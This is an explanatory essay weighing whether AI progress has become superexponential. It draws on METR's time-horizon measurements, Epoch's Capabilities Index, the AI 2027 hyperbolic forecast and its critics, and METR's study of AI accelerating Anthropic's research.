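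## Is AI progress now faster than exponential?

AI could be improving at an accelerating rate even though the chips it runs on are not, because companies also spend more on AI each year, find better ways to train it, and now use it to help build its successors. The best-known evidence is that METR's time horizons have grown faster since about 2024 than before. But growth is superexponential only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, and whether it does is much less clear.

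### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR paid skilled professionals to do many of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It relied on estimates for the rest. Each AI system attempts every task several times.

AI systems usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a falling curve to each system's results. The formula that METR (2026) gives is equivalent to

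p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is only about 70 minutes, so a headline about a "12-hour" AI system is hard to interpret without the success rate.

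An AI system's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, in human working time. METR (2026) warns against the common mistake of reading it as how long the system can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each task. Someone who already knew the project could often finish sooner, so a two-hour horizon is closer to two hours of a new contractor's work than of an experienced employee's.

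### Three overlapping trends

In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The table shows METR's (2026) doubling times for the 50 percent horizon and the yearly growth each implies.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
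| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time gets shorter in each row, but because the periods overlap, a single speed-up could produce this pattern without continuing acceleration. If the horizon doubled every eight months until the end of 2023 and every three months in 2024 and 2025, the average doubling time would be 5.4 months since 2019, 3.8 months since 2023 and 3 months since 2024.

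Periods that don't overlap make a fairer comparison. On the new tasks, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. It doubled about every 5.7 months in the first period and every 3.7 months in the second, but at least one more period is needed to tell whether the acceleration continued. The estimates are also rough. METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the doubling time in the second period could be anywhere from 2.5 to 6 months. This probably overstates the uncertainty, since METR tested all three models on many of the same tasks.

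The choice of tasks also affects the trend. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the old tasks and 91 times as long on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but it had no rigid rule for choosing them and says they probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

METR still describes the trend as exponential. In its original March 2025 paper, an exponential fitted the data since 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But an exponential, two accelerating curves and one that levels off all fit the results up to December 2025 about equally well, and their forecasts are very different. Adding the oldest AI models creates a visible bend that none of these smooth curves fits well. A piecewise exponential might fit better, as with computing hardware.

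Progress may have sped up just once, because AI companies began doing much more reinforcement learning around 2024. This method trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It had been a small part of their training budgets, so they could increase it very quickly for a while. Once it was a large part, they could no longer expand it at that pace without expanding the whole budget. If this caused most of the acceleration, growth should eventually slow again.

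A total's growth rate can also rise when none of its parts is growing any faster. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined growth rate rose towards tenfold a year, but it would stop there unless one of the companies started growing faster.

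### Running out of long tasks

METR's doubling time of 89 days was slightly too short because its model mistakenly discouraged steep curves, which made the strongest systems' 50 percent horizons too long. When METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, recent horizons fell by up to 20 percent, while older ones changed less. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, so the correction would add only a few days to the doubling time. Later estimates have mostly been near four months, the figure that Kokotajlo's group adopted in April.

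The bigger problem is that the best AI systems can now do most of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR has human times for only five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. That estimate was twice the one for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and it made many people think AI progress was speeding up. Lee says nobody can tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

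METR's own checks support him. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, while most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10 percent. If GPT-5.2's horizon stayed at around six hours, the improvement in those two months was about a fifth, not a doubling. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 was simply very good at a few of them that involved optimising code.

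Results on easy tasks can also affect the curve in unexpected ways. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR tried counting all of those failures as successes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved, because the failures had been keeping the curve shallow. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

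Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could make growth look superexponential when it isn't. METR estimates that 80 percent of its expert guesses are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, just as the top scores in an exam tend to include some luck. This inflates the horizons of the best systems most. Correcting for it might reduce those horizons by about 30 percent, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent.

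When METR added the Mythos preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The competing curves differ most in that range. People have therefore started to estimate horizons indirectly. Naam cites a chart by Todd that puts the best systems at 30 to 40 hours in late 2026, which is longer than any task METR has. Todd got this figure by converting Anthropic's internal capability scores into hours, so it isn't independent evidence that the horizon is still growing at the old rate.

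### Points or hours?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks into one score. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen fairly steadily, by 14 to 16 points a year depending on the period measured. This looks like one acceleration, at about the same time as the one in METR's data, followed by steady growth.

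The same progress can appear as a straight line on Epoch's index and as an exponential in METR's time horizon. Naam reports that, among the models METR has tested, each five-point gain on the index went with about one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At fifteen points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which agrees well with METR's recent trend.

Whether AI progress is linear or exponential depends on the unit. A year's progress might raise the index from 150 to 165 and the horizon from one hour to eight, and the next year's might raise them to 180 and 64 hours. The same progress is then linear in the index and exponential in the horizon. Neither unit is more correct than the other. Degrees and metres have fixed definitions that don't depend on AI, but the size of an index point depends on the statistical model.

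The horizon is easier to interpret than the index because it is measured in hours of human work, but some doublings may be harder than others. Going from one minute to two might require different skills from going from one month to two. If later doublings needed fewer index points, the horizon could grow superexponentially even if the index rose linearly. Several *AI 2027* contributors expect something like this.

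### A curve that reaches infinity

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues' *AI 2027* forecasting model included a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. They argued that long tasks require many of the same skills. To go from day-long tasks to week-long ones, an AI system may have to learn to plan, notice its mistakes and keep track of what it has done. Once it can do month-long tasks, it may have much less to learn before it can do two-month ones.

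If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. The time for all the remaining doublings is

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months. The table compares this with a constant doubling time of four months.

| Doublings | Increase in horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
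|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 20 months | 16 months |
| 10 | About a thousandfold | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | About a millionfold | 80 months | 35 months |
| 40 | About a trillionfold | 160 months | 39 months |

This is hyperbolic growth, not double-exponential growth. The next doubling always takes a tenth of the time left before the curve reaches infinity, so the doubling time falls steadily to zero. A double exponential whose doubling time started at four months and fell by 10 percent a year would double about 12 times in the first 40 months, compared with ten times for a plain exponential. Anyone who cites *AI 2027*'s curve in support of Kurzweil's double exponential is therefore using a much more extreme forecast.

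An infinite horizon is more plausible than infinite computing power because METR measures a task by how long it takes a person. If an AI system were at least as good as people at tasks of every length, its success rate might not fall to half at any length, and its horizon would then be infinite. If such a system ever exists, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential. This is a good argument that the trend will eventually bend upward, but it doesn't show when. The horizon could keep doubling every four months for years and then shoot up.

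The blogger titotal criticised the model in June 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal thought the group had given too little reason for such an influential assumption, and found that the accelerating curve matched METR's older data poorly when extended backwards. Another objection was that the predicted date hardly depended on how capable AI already was. In the model, systems with horizons of one minute and one week would both reach an infinite horizon in 40 months if both horizons were initially doubling every four months.

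Lifland accepted some of the criticisms in his reply and corrected errors in the model, but he still thought superexponential growth was likely enough to include. He argued that there were too few data points to choose a curve by fit alone, so a forecaster also had to think about what longer tasks require. That is reasonable, since a good fit to short tasks is weak evidence about tasks that take months. But it also means the model's early dates came largely from its makers' judgement rather than METR's measurements.

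If the doubling time was four months at the start of 2025 and shrank by 10 percent with every doubling, it should have fallen to about two and a half months by April 2026. Kokotajlo himself was using four months at that point. That is slight evidence against a 10 percent reduction, but METR's measurements have become so uncertain that a smaller reduction could easily go unnoticed.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

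The horizon could also grow faster if AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up this research. But AI companies hold most of the evidence, and until recently they chose what to publish.

According to a widely repeated figure, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Writing code is only part of research, so research didn't necessarily speed up as much. METR (2026) used standard economic models to estimate how much more research got done. In one of them, the Cobb–Douglas model, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding and now produces eight times as much code does about 2.8 (√8) times as much research. All of the models gave more than a twofold increase. But METR assumed that each line of code was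 as useful as before, and AI may write longer code than people do.

Faster researchers don't necessarily mean faster progress, because they still have to wait for experiments, which use a limited supply of chips, and many of their ideas fail. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's case. The staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could do all of it.

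In November METR published the results of its 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which found that progress was about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main measurement, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own version of Epoch's index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's own range was wider, from 1.3 to 3.

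The acceleration is harder to see in Anthropic's released models. Their earlier trend was 13.6 points a year. The Mythos preview was 5.8 points above that trend, about five months ahead of schedule, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above it. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

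METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of it to AI but called that figure very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had given them little thought, and because programmers in an earlier METR experiment had been slower with AI than without it. If the polls were right, something else in the research process must have limited the speedup in overall progress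 to a factor of about two.

AI systems working alone have done less well. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR estimated that each further one percent improvement cost about $2,500 in human work, so $10,000 of human work would yield roughly 4 percent. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains from two older models turned out to be noise. The cost of human work is a rough estimate, and volunteers had already found the easy improvements, but the result fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI mostly sped up research by assisting people.

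Anthropic's redactions weaken the METR report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that they make the work harder to check. He says the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

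METR seems unlikely to have simply repeated what Anthropic wanted to hear. Anthropic had some reason to prefer a lower number, since it was publicly asking the industry to slow down and was about to sell shares. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it free access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

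METR itself has more serious doubts, and Infobae reports two of them. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate how much AI has improved. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration was a return to normal.

Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, growth is superexponential only if the pace keeps rising. METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and isn't confident that it found them all. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads, and calculated that Claude would lead most of it by mid-2027 and perhaps nearly all by the end of that year. That share can't exceed 100 percent, so it can't keep growing at its past rate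 for long. And if discoveries get harder to make, progress can accelerate further only if AI's growing contribution outweighs the added difficulty.

### Catching up, spending more and doing real work

Naam disputes both the cause of Anthropic's acceleration and its importance. He thinks much of it came from Anthropic catching up with companies that had been ahead. This could explain how Anthropic's pace nearly doubled while the best score by any company on Epoch's index kept rising at much the same rate. A company can catch up by copying methods others have shown to work, but it can't keep gaining that way once it leads. It may also be that Anthropic's latest gains haven't reached the index yet, because Epoch can test only models outsiders can use.

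Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR. Besides buying computing power for training, a company can hire more researchers, pay for more experiments, and run more copies of its AI models to help with the work. If Anthropic bought a lot more AI labour, an economist might credit the money and METR might credit the AI. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI itself.

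Naam has also estimated the gap between benchmarks and real work. He thinks AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure was adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Horizons calculated from Epoch's index are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. METR had expected some difference, because an employee who knows the project works faster than the people METR timed, but Naam says it expected a gap of at most about tenfold.

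If the gap between the benchmark and real-work horizons stayed at 33-fold, it would only delay the forecasts by about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. But OpenAI's horizon on real work grew more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026, so the gap was widening. If this continues, useful work could grow exponentially, or more slowly, even if the benchmark trend is superexponential.

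However, four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed. As AI improves, researchers give it tasks they would previously have done themselves, and these may be harder than older tasks of the same length. That would hide some of the improvement. METR's fixed set of tasks doesn't have this problem, but it leaves out the vague requests and unfamiliar code that seem to cause many of the failures inside the companies.

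The two kinds of data may also measure different stages of the same process. An AI system that often fails can still help Anthropic's researchers a lot, as long as they can quickly spot the failures and try again. The system would have to succeed without them to take over the research. If AI starts to drive its own progress, Anthropic's pace should rise well above twice the old rate, and OpenAI's horizon on real work should start growing faster too. If the pace levels off at around twice the old rate, late 2025 will look like another break in a piecewise exponential.
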